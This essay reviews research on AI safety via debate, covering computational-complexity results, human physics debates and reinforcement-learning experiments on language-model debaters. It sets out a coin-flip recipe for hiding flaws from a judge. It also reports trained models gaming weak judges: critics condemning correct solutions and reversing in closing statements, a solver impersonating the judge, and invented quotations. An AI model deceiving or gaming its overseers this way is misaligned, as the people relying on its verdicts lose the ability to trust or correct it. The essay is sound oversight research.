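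Bob can do better by estimating, before each choice, which side holds more solutions. Belief propagation and survey propagation make similar estimates by passing messages between variables and clauses. The algorithm then fixes a variable and repeats. *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (2024) reports that, at least for large k, later work disproved physicists' hope that survey propagation would work close to the density where solutions vanish. Any reliable strategy for Bob would be an algorithm for finding solutions, since he could play the debate in private and write down the assignment at the end. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm that is sure to work on most formulas between the two densities.

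Nobody here knows a hidden answer, not even Alice, whereas the maker of an RSA number knows its factors. Bob can defend himself by showing the judge the theorem that formulas of this density almost always have solutions, which is similar to using Fermat's calculation for composite numbers. This works only if the judge knows that the formula was random. If Alice wrote it, she could have hidden a contradiction in it, and the number of clauses would not show whether it has a solution.

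The evidence that these formulas are hard comes from how their solutions are arranged. Near the density where Fix stops, the solutions break up into a vast number of separate clusters. In a typical solution, almost every variable is frozen, meaning that changing it requires changing a sizeable fraction of the others. A method that improves an assignment a few variables at a time is therefore likely to get stuck.

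A related argument rules out whole classes of algorithms. Suppose an algorithm solves random formulas and is stable, meaning that changing one clause barely changes its output. Start with one random formula and replace its clauses one by one until all have been replaced. The outputs for the first and last formulas will have little in common, so at some step the algorithm must output a solution at an intermediate distance from the first one. If the formulas have no two solutions at that distance, no such algorithm exists. For random k-SAT, this gap between pairs of solutions only appears at about half the density where solutions vanish. Bresler and Huang extended the argument to much lower densities by ruling out an arrangement of many solutions instead of two. They proved that low-degree polynomials, a class that includes Fix and limited versions of belief and survey propagation, fail above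 about 4.9 times the density that Fix reaches.

This is strong evidence for large k, but taken at face value, clauses need at least 22 literals before 4.9 times Fix's density falls below the density where solutions vanish. Such formulas have millions of clauses per variable. The theorem also doesn't cover every efficient algorithm. Random systems of linear equations can also have clustered solutions, yet Gaussian elimination solves them easily.

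### Formulas aimed at one solver

Someone may still find a better algorithm for random formulas, but Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages are Hard on the Worst-Case*, proved a result that covers every efficient SAT algorithm, including those not yet invented. The result uses samplable distributions, meaning distributions that an efficient program with access to random numbers can generate. Gutfreund and colleagues treat these as a reasonable model of real-life questions, since the model assumes only that whatever produces the questions isn't doing an infeasible amount of computation.

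Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma showed that if P ≠ NP, then for every polynomial-time SAT algorithm there is a samplable distribution on which it gives the wrong answer at least one time in six, for infinitely many formula lengths. For algorithms that use random numbers, they made the slightly stronger assumption that NP ≠ RP and got an error rate of 3 percent. Vereshchagin's *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* raised the rate for such algorithms to almost one in three.

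The proof makes the solver find its own mistakes. Call the solver B, and suppose that it only outputs "yes" or "no". One can use B to build a second program, S, that looks for an actual solution. S asks B whether the formula has a solution. If B outputs "yes", S sets the first variable to 0 and then to 1, asks B about each version, and continues with one for which B outputs "yes". There are three ways for this to end:

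- S reaches a complete assignment and checks that it is a solution.
- B outputs "no" at the start, and S stops.
- B contradicts itself, for example by outputting "yes" for a formula and "no" for both versions of it. At least one of these three answers must be wrong.

The statement "some formula of length n has a solution, but S fails to find one" is in NP because, if it is true, the formula and its solution prove it, and a computer can check the proof by running S. A standard translation therefore turns the statement into a SAT formula, F. If P ≠ NP, then for infinitely many lengths n, S fails on some formula that has a solution, so F also has a solution.

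The procedure first runs S on F. If B outputs "no", it is wrong about F. If B's answers contradict each other, it is wrong about one of three known formulas. If S finds a solution to F, that solution encodes a formula x that has a solution S can't find. The procedure then runs S on x. S can't succeed, so either B wrongly outputs "no" for x or its answers again contradict each other. In every case, the procedure ends with at most three formulas, and B is guaranteed to be wrong about at least one. The procedure may not identify which one, just as Bob may know that one of two claims is false without knowing which.

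The generator may need much more time than the solver that fails on its formulas. If B takes n^a steps on a formula of length n, F has to describe that computation, so F is at least about n^a symbols long. Running B on F takes about (n^a)^a = n^(a²) steps, and Gutfreund and colleagues give a bound of n^(d·a²) for the generator, for some constant d. Suppose a = 2 and, generously, d = 1. Producing a formula of length 1,000 could then take 10^12 steps, while B takes only 10^6 steps to answer it incorrectly.

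The result therefore applies to an adversary who knows which solver she faces and has enough computing power to run it on much larger problems. If someone replaces the solver with a slower and better one, she may need a new generator and more time. Cryptography needs a single distribution that is bad for every efficient solver, but this result only guarantees that each efficient solver has some bad distribution. Gutfreund and colleagues did construct a single distribution that is bad for all of them, but generating it takes slightly more than polynomial time, and the guaranteed error rate may shrink slowly towards zero as formulas get longer.

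In a debate between two copies of the same model, Alice has no such advantage in computing power once the debate begins, though someone who spends a month preparing questions for the debate does. The failure would also differ from an obfuscated argument. In the debate about a random formula, Bob knows the right answer but can't demonstrate it. If he relies on a solver that an adversary has targeted, he may be wrong and defend a false answer in good faith.

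### Professor Grouse and the five worlds

*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) also considers how easily an adversary can find hard questions, in a story that explains its five possible worlds. According to legend, the young Gauss embarrassed his teacher by instantly adding the numbers from 1 to 100. Impagliazzo imagines the teacher, Professor Grouse, seeking revenge by setting problems that Gauss can't solve. Grouse has to be able to show the class an answer afterwards, so he chooses problems in NP. Whether he can succeed depends on unsettled questions about complexity.

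| World | What is true there | What Grouse can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | NP problems are easy, even in the worst case | Nothing, since Gauss can solve any problem whose answer is easy to check |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average for every samplable distribution | Find hard problems, but only by working much longer than Gauss |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist | Easily set problems that neither he nor Gauss can solve |
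| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography doesn't | Set problems that he can answer and Gauss can't |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Agree on such a problem with a favourite pupil while Gauss listens |

In Heuristica, Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day to solve, and a year to find one that takes Gauss more than a month. In Pessiland, Grouse can produce hard problems quickly, but he can't produce their answers along with them. A dishonest debater doesn't need the answers, so Pessiland suits her purposes as well as Cryptomania does.

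In Heuristica, Gauss may need a different method for each source of problems. The theorem of Gutfreund and colleagues rules out Super-Heuristica, their name for a world where NP problems are hard in the worst case but a single method works well on every samplable distribution. If Gauss commits to one efficient method and Grouse knows what it is, Grouse can eventually produce problems that defeat it.

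Even ordinary Heuristica might be less pleasant than it sounds. Impagliazzo points out that the time needed to solve a problem there can depend on how long someone took to think it up. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution suggests the next problem. The total time spent then triples with every problem, and after ten problems it is about 59,000 times what it took to think up the first. He also considers designing the smallest circuit for some task. A method for checking circuits might work on almost all of them, but a designer cares about the smallest ones, which result from a long search and may be the rare cases on which the method fails.

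Impagliazzo also notes that the distributions that arise in practice are often hard to characterise, so an algorithm's performance on a mathematically convenient distribution may be a poor guide to its performance on real problems.

### How far this carries over to questions in ordinary language

Anyone can write a SAT formula as an English question, for example by asking who can attend a meeting given a long list of conditions about who will come with whom. Answering English questions is therefore at least as hard as SAT in the worst case. This doesn't show that hard questions are common, because there is no agreed distribution for questions in English. Bogdanov and Trevisan say that researchers haven't yet found the right techniques for applying average-case theory to natural problems and distributions, even within NP.

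The industrial formulas give some reason for optimism, since most families were manageable despite the hardness of the worst case. But it would be risky to conclude that ordinary questions are safe for debate. Even among formulas of the same type, generated by one tool from one benchmark, some families were easy and others were exponentially hard. One circuit was hard for odd numbers of steps and easy for even ones. Similarly, if debates about a sample of bridge designs went well, a debate about the next design still might not. An AI debater that learned its skill from examples may also depend on familiar presentation, as the solvers did before Zhang and colleagues scrambled their formulas.

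Results about random formulas apply less well to debate, because they depend on picking every clause independently from a known distribution, and the facts about a bridge, for example, don't arise that way. These results do show that a flaw can be hard to find even when nobody planted a secret, so one can't dismiss obfuscated arguments as a peculiarity of cryptography.

The theorem about targeted formulas applies only loosely to ordinary questions. Its proof needs a question that the solver can split into two smaller questions of the same form, and answers that a computer can check at the end. The question of whether a bridge will survive a century of storms has neither property. The proof also gives the solver a formula that describes the solver's own computation. For a large neural network, that formula would be far longer than anything the network could take as input.

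A much cruder attack is to try thousands of questions on a copy of the honest debater and keep the ones it loses. No theorem guarantees that this will work, but the adversary doesn't need to understand the model. Someone who wants to test debate this way before relying on it also needs the true answer to any question that the debaters argue about inconclusively, because otherwise she can't say which of them should have won. Gutfreund and colleagues' generator doesn't supply the right answers to its formulas, and they left open whether P ≠ NP is enough to produce hard formulas together with their solutions.

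## Physics questions debated by people in 2020

Barnes and Christiano based their worry about ordinary questions on debates that people held about physics puzzles. One puzzle was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water, the melted ice weighs as much as before, and the air weighs almost nothing. Nobody designed this question to be computationally hard, and a good physics student can answer it, but a layperson who hears two physicists disagree about it may not know whom to believe.

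### Debaters, judges and questions

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the first phase of this work, done at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Human experts stood in for powerful AI models. One debater defended the right answer and stayed honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time.

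The team first showed transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and planned to compare their accuracy with that of people who had seen no debate. The workers rushed, but debates still failed too often when the team brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and who spent about an hour on each debate. The team dropped the statistical comparisons and concentrated on improving the rules. They reasoned that if a debate format favours honesty, judges should be right almost every time, which is quicker to check than a small gain over a baseline.

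The debaters in the 2020 experiments were people who, Barnes told Filan, knew more physics than the judges and had thought more about it. Judges recruited through another online service, Positly, again paid too little attention, so Barnes and Christiano introduced a screening test that selected careful readers who didn't know much physics. To pass, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

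The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of concepts but little calculation. Barnes and colleagues looked for questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, and that had no simple, decisive argument for the right answer. They had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos showed what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could explain why. The researchers didn't expect debate to work when a debater's only reason for an answer is having seen what happens.

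### Closing off other dishonest tactics

In the early debates, people took turns writing free text, and the dishonest debater often won by being evasive. In one debate about ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same if the ice varied in density. His opponent avoided answering by asking what "varying" meant and adding another question.

The team's 2019 rules replaced free text with rounds. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then object to parts of each other's argument. A debater can concede or challenge an objection. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate, so the judge only has to settle one small dispute.

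The choice of objection matters a great deal. In 2019 the team let the dishonest debater choose the objection, as a deliberately harsh test. Later, a debater could give up a small part of his score for the right to choose. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times, trace the mistake to something the judge can see, and win back the points he gave up, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake.

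Dishonest debaters could also exploit ambiguous words. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step his opponent attacked.

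To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of his opponent from the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it has to pick a meaning of "the iceberg" without knowing which one will be convenient. Nobody can copy a person, so the team proposed two substitutes. A teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate can answer, or the debaters can replay the debate from the point where the misunderstanding began.

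None of these rules helps against an obfuscated argument. Alice can answer every question directly, use every word in one sense, and give the same answers as her copy, because she doesn't know where her mistake is either. Bob can pay to choose the next topic, but he doesn't know which to choose.

### An early case with two water pipes

Barnes ran into the problem while playing both sides of a debate about whether two pipes squirt water equally far. She was sure that without friction they must, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue the opposite. Bernoulli's principle says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure than the other, and higher pressure makes water squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say which step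 was at fault.

She might still have won by telling the judge about the perpetual motion machine. But the judge would then have had to weigh two whole arguments against each other, whereas the rounds were meant to let the judge decide one narrow point. The team doubted that weighing whole arguments would work in subjects the judge understands less well.

Barnes and colleagues also described a numerical version, in which Alice spreads a small lie until it is practically undetectable. Suppose both debaters know that a large range contains exactly 1,000,000 numbers with some property. They can estimate how many lie in any part of the range, but can count exactly only in very small parts. Alice claims that the total is 1,000,008. Her estimates for the two halves add up to 999,990, so she adds 9 to each to reach her false total. Bob has the same estimates and can't tell which half to dispute,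 so he chooses at random. If the estimates are good, each random choice roughly halves the remaining excess. After 20 rounds, the expected excess is 8/2^20, or less than 1/100,000, so Alice's figure for the part they can count is almost certainly correct.

### A recipe based on coin flips

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought a debater could deliberately produce such situations on almost any topic. Alice starts with the answer she has to defend. She picks a related subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right, and about 50 percent likely to be true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim has to sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough that assuming it when it is false would help her case. She then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer, and defends each of these two claims in the same way.

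Suppose Alice's answer is wrong. If Bob disputes the subclaim, about half the time he is disputing something true. If he accepts it, about half the time Alice gains a false premise. After many repetitions, she is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support a false conclusion easily.

The logical construction with 1,024 subclaims is an exact version of this recipe, and its first two levels show how the flaw moves around. Let F be the false claim, and write A ⇒ F for "if A, then F", which is false only when A is true and F is false. Alice picks a proposition A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both A and A ⇒ F. If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first one is. She then picks two more such propositions, B and C, and splits each claim again:

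- A becomes B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A.
- A ⇒ F becomes C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F).

Exactly one of these four claims is false, and which one depends on the propositions:

| If these hold | The false claim is |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false, B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A is true, C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true, C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

In the second row, B is false, so B ⇒ A is true. (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A is false because its first part is true and its second part is false. Both claims that start from A ⇒ F are true, because A ⇒ F is true whenever A is false.

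If the propositions are independent, each row has a probability of one quarter. At depth ten, one of the 1,024 claims at the ends of the tree (its leaves) is false. Alice needs only ten propositions, since she can use the same one throughout a level. Bob has to settle all ten to find the false leaf.

The recipe therefore hides her flaw well only if Bob knows almost nothing about her propositions. If he is only guessing, he reaches the false leaf, and she loses, in about 0.1 percent of debates. That rises to about 6 percent if he is right about each proposition 75 percent of the time, and to about 35 percent if he is right 90 percent of the time.

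Alice also needs leaves that a layperson can judge. The logical version lacks them because its claims get longer at every level, and the judge can't rule on (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A until somebody has settled A and B. In a physics debate, the subclaims must become simpler as the debate goes on, but the early ones must be too hard for either debater to settle. Both conditions are easy to meet with RSA-2048, where each leaf is a single division and the number of leaves is astronomical. A puzzle about melting ice may not have enough places to hide a mistake from someone who understands floating bodies.

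### The argument trees

Barnes and Christiano published dishonest argument trees for three physics questions, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers to the questions below a node should together imply the dishonest answer at that node. In one tree, answering "yes" to two subquestions supports the conclusion "It speeds up". The flaw can be in a single node, where the dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one, or in a step where the dishonest answers below a node don't imply the one at that node.

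Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaws except by checking every node. At the early branches, they couldn't tell which half of a tree contained the mistake. As far as they could tell, someone could build such a tree for every physics question they had been studying, and it would look no different from an honest argument. Their new observation was that in debates in ordinary language, a dishonest debater can often make optimal play infeasible for her opponent. They took this to suggest a fairly general strategy, not just a difficulty with certain questions.

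A reader of their post found it odd that the honest debater gave the subclaims in the ball's tree the same probabilities as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false. The rules let Bob express this knowledge with conditional probabilities. If he knows that two of Alice's claims can't both be true, he can give the first a probability of 50 percent, and the second a probability of zero if the first is true. Without such conditions, he would have to give each claim 50 percent, which suggests a 25 percent chance that both are true. But stating his uncertainty precisely doesn't help him choose a branch.

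For comparison, Barnes and Christiano drew parts of two honest trees. Each had around 30 nodes when it was less than half complete. In a tree for a puzzle about three icebergs, it took more than 20 nodes to reach the bottom of just one branch. The explanation of the ice cube puzzle is short for someone who accepts that a floating object displaces its own weight. But an opponent can dispute that principle, and then the honest debater has to argue for it.

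The debaters barely disagreed at the leaves of the honest trees. At the largest gap, the honest debater gave a probability of about 100 percent and the dishonest one 96 percent. Small doubts are enough for the dishonest side, because an argument that depends on 60 independent steps, each 96 percent likely, has only a 9 percent chance of being right.

The judge would need to be very confident to reject those doubts, because of how the debaters score points. Suppose a claim is 98 percent likely to be true. If the debater whose number was closer to the truth won, someone who said 99.99 percent would beat an honest opponent who said 98 percent whenever the claim was true, which is 98 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

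Under a logarithmic rule of this kind, an honest debater who says 99.9 percent when his opponent says 96 percent gains ln(0.999/0.96), or about 0.04 points, if the claim is true, and loses ln(0.04/0.001), or about 3.7 points, if it is false. A judge should favour him only if she is at least 98.9 percent sure that the claim is true. Barnes and Christiano said the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

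In a dishonest tree with 1,024 leaves, Alice says that a given leaf is certainly true. Bob knows that one of the leaves is false but not which one, so he gives this leaf a 99.9 percent chance of being true. The leaf is almost always true, so the judge usually sees a true claim and two debaters who nearly agree about it, much as in an honest tree.

Barnes and Christiano considered whether something else might distinguish the dishonest trees. A dishonest tree doesn't reflect how its author came to a belief, but an honest debater who relied on intuition also has to construct an argument afterwards, because the judge doesn't share the intuition. Both the honest and dishonest trees were long and failed if one step failed.

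The reader who had commented on the ball suggested that Bob could start a debate about whether Alice's argument was of this suspicious kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but she worried that Bob's only reasons might be that he has solved many physics problems and feels that Alice's approach would get messy, which he can't prove to a layperson. She told Filan that she might find an argument in mechanics suspicious because energy arguments are generally simpler than arguments about forces, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

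### How strong the evidence is

The same reader asked whether Barnes and Christiano had tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the trees. Barnes replied that they hadn't done so systematically and that she would be excited to see such experiments. In April 2021 she told Filan that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown" that a debater can produce such arguments. The team had written and looked over a number of them, and it seemed to them that someone could get good at producing them with practice. Barnes was pessimistic herself, but she didn't think the work had shown enough that other people should necessarily believe the claim.

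Barnes and Christiano didn't measure how often an honest debater loses to an obfuscated argument. They published dishonest argument trees for only three questions, all about physics. Even if those three had been a random sample of physics questions, success on all of them would be compatible with such arguments working on as few as 37 percent of physics questions. At that rate, three successes out of three would still happen one time in 20.

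The physics questions weren't a random sample. Barnes and colleagues wanted questions that were "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't", which helps find faults in a debate format but is a poor way to estimate how common those faults are. They avoided questions with a simple, decisive argument for the right answer, where Bob could most easily ignore Alice's tree and win with his own argument. They also avoided ambiguous questions and questions that people can answer only from observation, where debate may do worse. So the selection doesn't clearly make debate look better or worse than it would on the questions people actually ask.

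The result could also change with AI debaters. Barnes suggested that people may not be naturally good at constructing obfuscated arguments, and that models could be better at it. But an honest model might be better than a physicist at finding flaws, and debates between people can't show which side would gain more.

The trees are better evidence about steering. The question came from a book and Alice had to defend the answer she was given, so she could choose only how to divide up her argument. If the flaws in the trees are as hard to find as Barnes and Christiano thought, a dishonest debater doesn't need any influence over the question distribution μ, at least for questions like these.

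### Barnes's reassessment in 2025

In June 2025, in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about a new debate protocol, Barnes gave two reasons why obfuscated arguments might rarely come up in practice. The first was that her recipe might not work for arbitrary claims, because of how the debaters' knowledge is organised. This could happen with the ice cube puzzle. A physicist who understands why things float can work out the truth of most relevant subclaims from that one principle, so Alice may run out of subclaims that he really finds 50 percent likely.

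Her second reason was that there may be a compact and stable honest argument for most things the debaters know. She thought exceptions were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate without any examples of translations, but might be rare. She also thought the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

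A debater can make a case much more reliable by giving independent reasons for it. An argument that depends on five steps, each 90 percent likely to be right, has a 59 percent chance of holding. If the debater instead offers five independent reasons, each 90 percent reliable, the chance that at least three are right is 99 percent. For the ice cube question, the debater might combine the argument about weight with an experiment in a marked glass and someone else's published measurement.

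Independent evidence for the right answer helps because it lets the judge distrust any long argument that fails if one step is wrong, even though it doesn't show Bob where Alice's flaw is. Barnes wrote in the same discussion that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a problem of completeness, since such distrust hurts honest debaters. If honest debaters can nearly always find an argument that doesn't depend on every step, the judge loses little by being so strict.

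The 2020 trees somewhat support the idea that the honest side could have done better. In the notes on the three-icebergs tree, its author admitted that the honest debater would probably lose if the judge ruled on one particular node. He would have to restructure that part to cover all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air. A better-prepared debater might have avoided this problem. But the same notes show how much care an honest argument can require, even on a simple question about ice in water, and extra lines of evidence make it longer still. Barnes said that compactness and stability trade off against each other, and that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree gives evidence about which debater is dishonest.

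Her reassessment weakens the original conclusion without overturning it. In 2020 she and Christiano thought that they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying, and that these arguments looked too much like honest ones for a judge to tell them apart. In 2025 she doubted that one could be built for every claim, and thought that better honest arguments might have removed much of the similarity. She offered no new debates in support, so her revised views, much like the original claim, still need to be tested.

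Jacob Pfau suggested one such test in the same discussion, in which the debaters would argue about whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge would not. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics wouldn't show which proof the textbook uses. The honest debater would have to argue from a sense of which proof is natural or clear. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this case.

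Irving agreed with Barnes about the need for experiments, and said that studies of debate and similar methods since the original debate paper had been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate and are required to reach the right answer very reliably. She argued that researchers who look only for a statistically significant improvement over a baseline need many debates, so each one has to be low-effort and shallow.

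## Debates between trained language models

Experiments with trained language models haven't yet shown how often hidden flaws come up when nobody plants them, though they should be better suited to finding out than the physics experiments, which used human debaters. People are slow and may not be good at building obfuscated arguments, while models can hold thousands of debates overnight and developers can train them to win. Researchers have found trained debaters fooling weak judges in several ways, but none of the teams discussed here counted the flaws that an equally capable opponent looked for and couldn't find.

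### Debates about reading passages

Many of the debates of 2023 and 2024 used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. In the AI company Anthropic's 2023 protocol, two debaters argued about a question with two possible answers. Only the debaters could read the passage, and researchers measured how often the judge picked the right answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and report that debate beat "consultancy", in which a single debater argues for one answer. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the benefit probably came from debaters finding the relevant lines for the judge.

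Questions like these, about a passage that both debaters have read, can't reveal obfuscated arguments. Suppose the question is why a ship's captain turned back, and a sentence in the passage says he saw that the fuel was low. A dishonest debater can blame a mutiny, but her opponent can search the whole passage and quote that sentence. To hide the flaw in her argument, she would need many subclaims that are hard to check, and the passage doesn't provide them.

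*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first gain in judge accuracy from training the debaters, after another researcher's attempt had failed. It also used QuALITY, so it has the same limitation.

### What training can find

Reinforcement learning has a model hold many debates and makes the winning arguments more likely, so it can make obfuscated arguments more common even if they are rare at first. Suppose Alice uses an obfuscated argument in one of every 10,000 debates. A test of 200 debates has a 2 percent chance of including one, while a training run of 100 steps with 512 debates each would include about five. If Alice wins those five, she will use obfuscated arguments more often.

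If she stumbles on an obfuscated argument in one in ten million debates, the same run has only a 0.5 percent chance of including one, and without one, training can't reward her for it. She might still learn to obfuscate in stages. In the coin-flip recipe from 2020, each extra level halves Bob's chance of reaching the false claim, so even a shallow version wins more often than a plain lie. But she first has to come up with subclaims that he can't settle. Bob has the same problem, since he can learn a way of finding flaws only if he sometimes tries it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe, and its plan for training the agent to be honest depends on "exploration guarantees".

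Sampling many arguments from a model not trained for debate and keeping the best is cheaper than training, but it explores less. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this approach on 28 questions about programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. Each question took more than 52,000 calls to the model and cost about $500. The team then calculated what would happen if each debater picked the most successful of, for example, ten attempts.

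On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made the judge more likely to accept them and the solutions less likely to be correct. Adding a critic reversed this, but choosing the most effective critiques made no measurable difference to the accuracy of the solutions. Arcadia Alignment suggests that the questions may have been too easy, or the pressure on the proposer too weak, for a better critic to matter. An argument that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.5 percent chance of being among 50 solutions, so this method would miss most rare tricks. It also can't show a model learning a trick on one question and using it on others.

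### Two training experiments in mathematics

In 2026, two teams used reinforcement learning to train models on debates about mathematics. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, on the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. The model played both sides, writing a solution as proposer and attacking one as critic. A judge decided whether the solution was right. In a longer version, the proposer could reply to the critique and the critic made a closing statement.

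The team compared these debates with two simpler kinds of training: one in which the proposer faced the judge without a critic, which they expected to work worst, and one that rewarded the proposer directly for correct answers, which they expected to work best. With a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, proposers became more accurate on new problems in all four kinds of training, and both debates ended up between the two extremes. With another copy of Qwen as the judge, the four results were hard to tell apart, and that judge could already recognise correct solutions almost perfectly at the start. The gain in accuracy is tentative because these comparisons come from a single random seed and the team had put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the proposer alone.

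The critic learned to win with tactics that had little to do with mathematics. In the longer debates, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it began to reject correct solutions. The critic condemned every solution in harsh, emotional language, calling it incomplete or short of the standard for a proof. It also learned to say at first that a solution looked right, then denounce it in the closing statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly with the Qwen judge.

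Researchers call this judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Wells and colleagues attributed it to the rules, which rewarded the critic only for getting solutions rejected and gave it the last word. The proposer kept improving anyway, apparently because giving the best solution was still to its advantage even when the judge rejected most solutions.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a similar experiment at Google DeepMind with stronger models and harder problems. They trained a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. Alice wrote a solution and Bob wrote a short critique. The judge gave eight verdicts, and Alice's reward was the fraction in her favour. If six of the eight accepted her answer, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

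Without Bob, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent, then fell as she learned to fool the judge. When training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of her solutions contained comments in which she impersonated the judge or Bob. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so adding Bob closed about 45 percent of the gap between that result and Alice's peak without him. Adding Bob also removed the need to stop training at the right moment, which is hard to do when nobody knows the correct answers.

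This only worked because Kenton and colleagues limited the length of Bob's critiques. In early trials without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. When the team weakened the judge by taking away its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless the designers restrict the players.

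### Persuasion or obfuscation?

An obfuscated argument in Barnes and Christiano's sense has a flaw that is very hard to locate. Nearly everything these critics and solvers learned was ordinary persuasion, which doesn't meet that definition. Anyone can expose an invented quotation by rereading the problem, and a solution in which Alice pretends to be the judge is obviously suspicious. An honest opponent could have identified exactly what was wrong, but either the judge was too weak to act on the objection or the rules gave the opponent no turn to raise it.

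The harsh critiques come closer to obfuscated arguments, because they resemble the part of the bridge example in which Bob dishonestly insists that a sound argument has a flaw but can't say where. But the solutions in MATH are short enough for a competent judge to check line by line, as the untrained Qwen judge did with almost no mistakes. The critiques persuaded a judge that couldn't do mathematics well, which is a different problem from an argument being too long for anyone to check.

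In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues gave Bob a fixed set of Alice's solutions and trained him using the correct answers. He learned to say accurately whether a solution was right, but improved very slowly when he had to bring the judge to the right verdict. Obfuscated arguments in Alice's solutions would produce this pattern, since Bob would know that she was wrong but be unable to show where. A judge that ignores good objections would also produce it, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judge was stubborn or its feedback too noisy. Bob's reward depended only on the verdict, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

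The rules also made Bob's task harder because the judge had to rule on Alice's final answer, not her reasoning. Even if Bob found a false step, the answer might still be right, so he or the judge might have to solve the problem again. And unlike in recursive debate, he couldn't narrow the dispute to a subclaim and continue from there.

Kenton and colleagues tried instructing Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did so clumsily, once writing that she was "supposed to give a wrong answer". Later in training she ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly, probably because this was an easier way to win. It is mildly encouraging that correct answers were rewarded more than false ones on these problems. But Alice got less and less practice at defending false answers, so the training can't show how well she could do it if she had to.

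### A first attempt at prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models in prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to counter obfuscated arguments. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each one a probability instead of choosing one to attack. Guan and Hou used small Llama models, mostly one with a billion parameters, and questions from QuALITY. They updated Bob after every batch of debates to make his probabilities more accurate, and Alice after every fifth batch to increase her reward.

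Neither Alice nor Bob learned much: Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and Alice's behaviour hardly changed. In one debate from a three-billion-parameter model, her subclaims had little connection to the claim they were meant to support, and Bob put the probabilities near 50 percent even though he could see the whole passage. An eight-billion-parameter model did no better after 120 rounds of training, which took four days.

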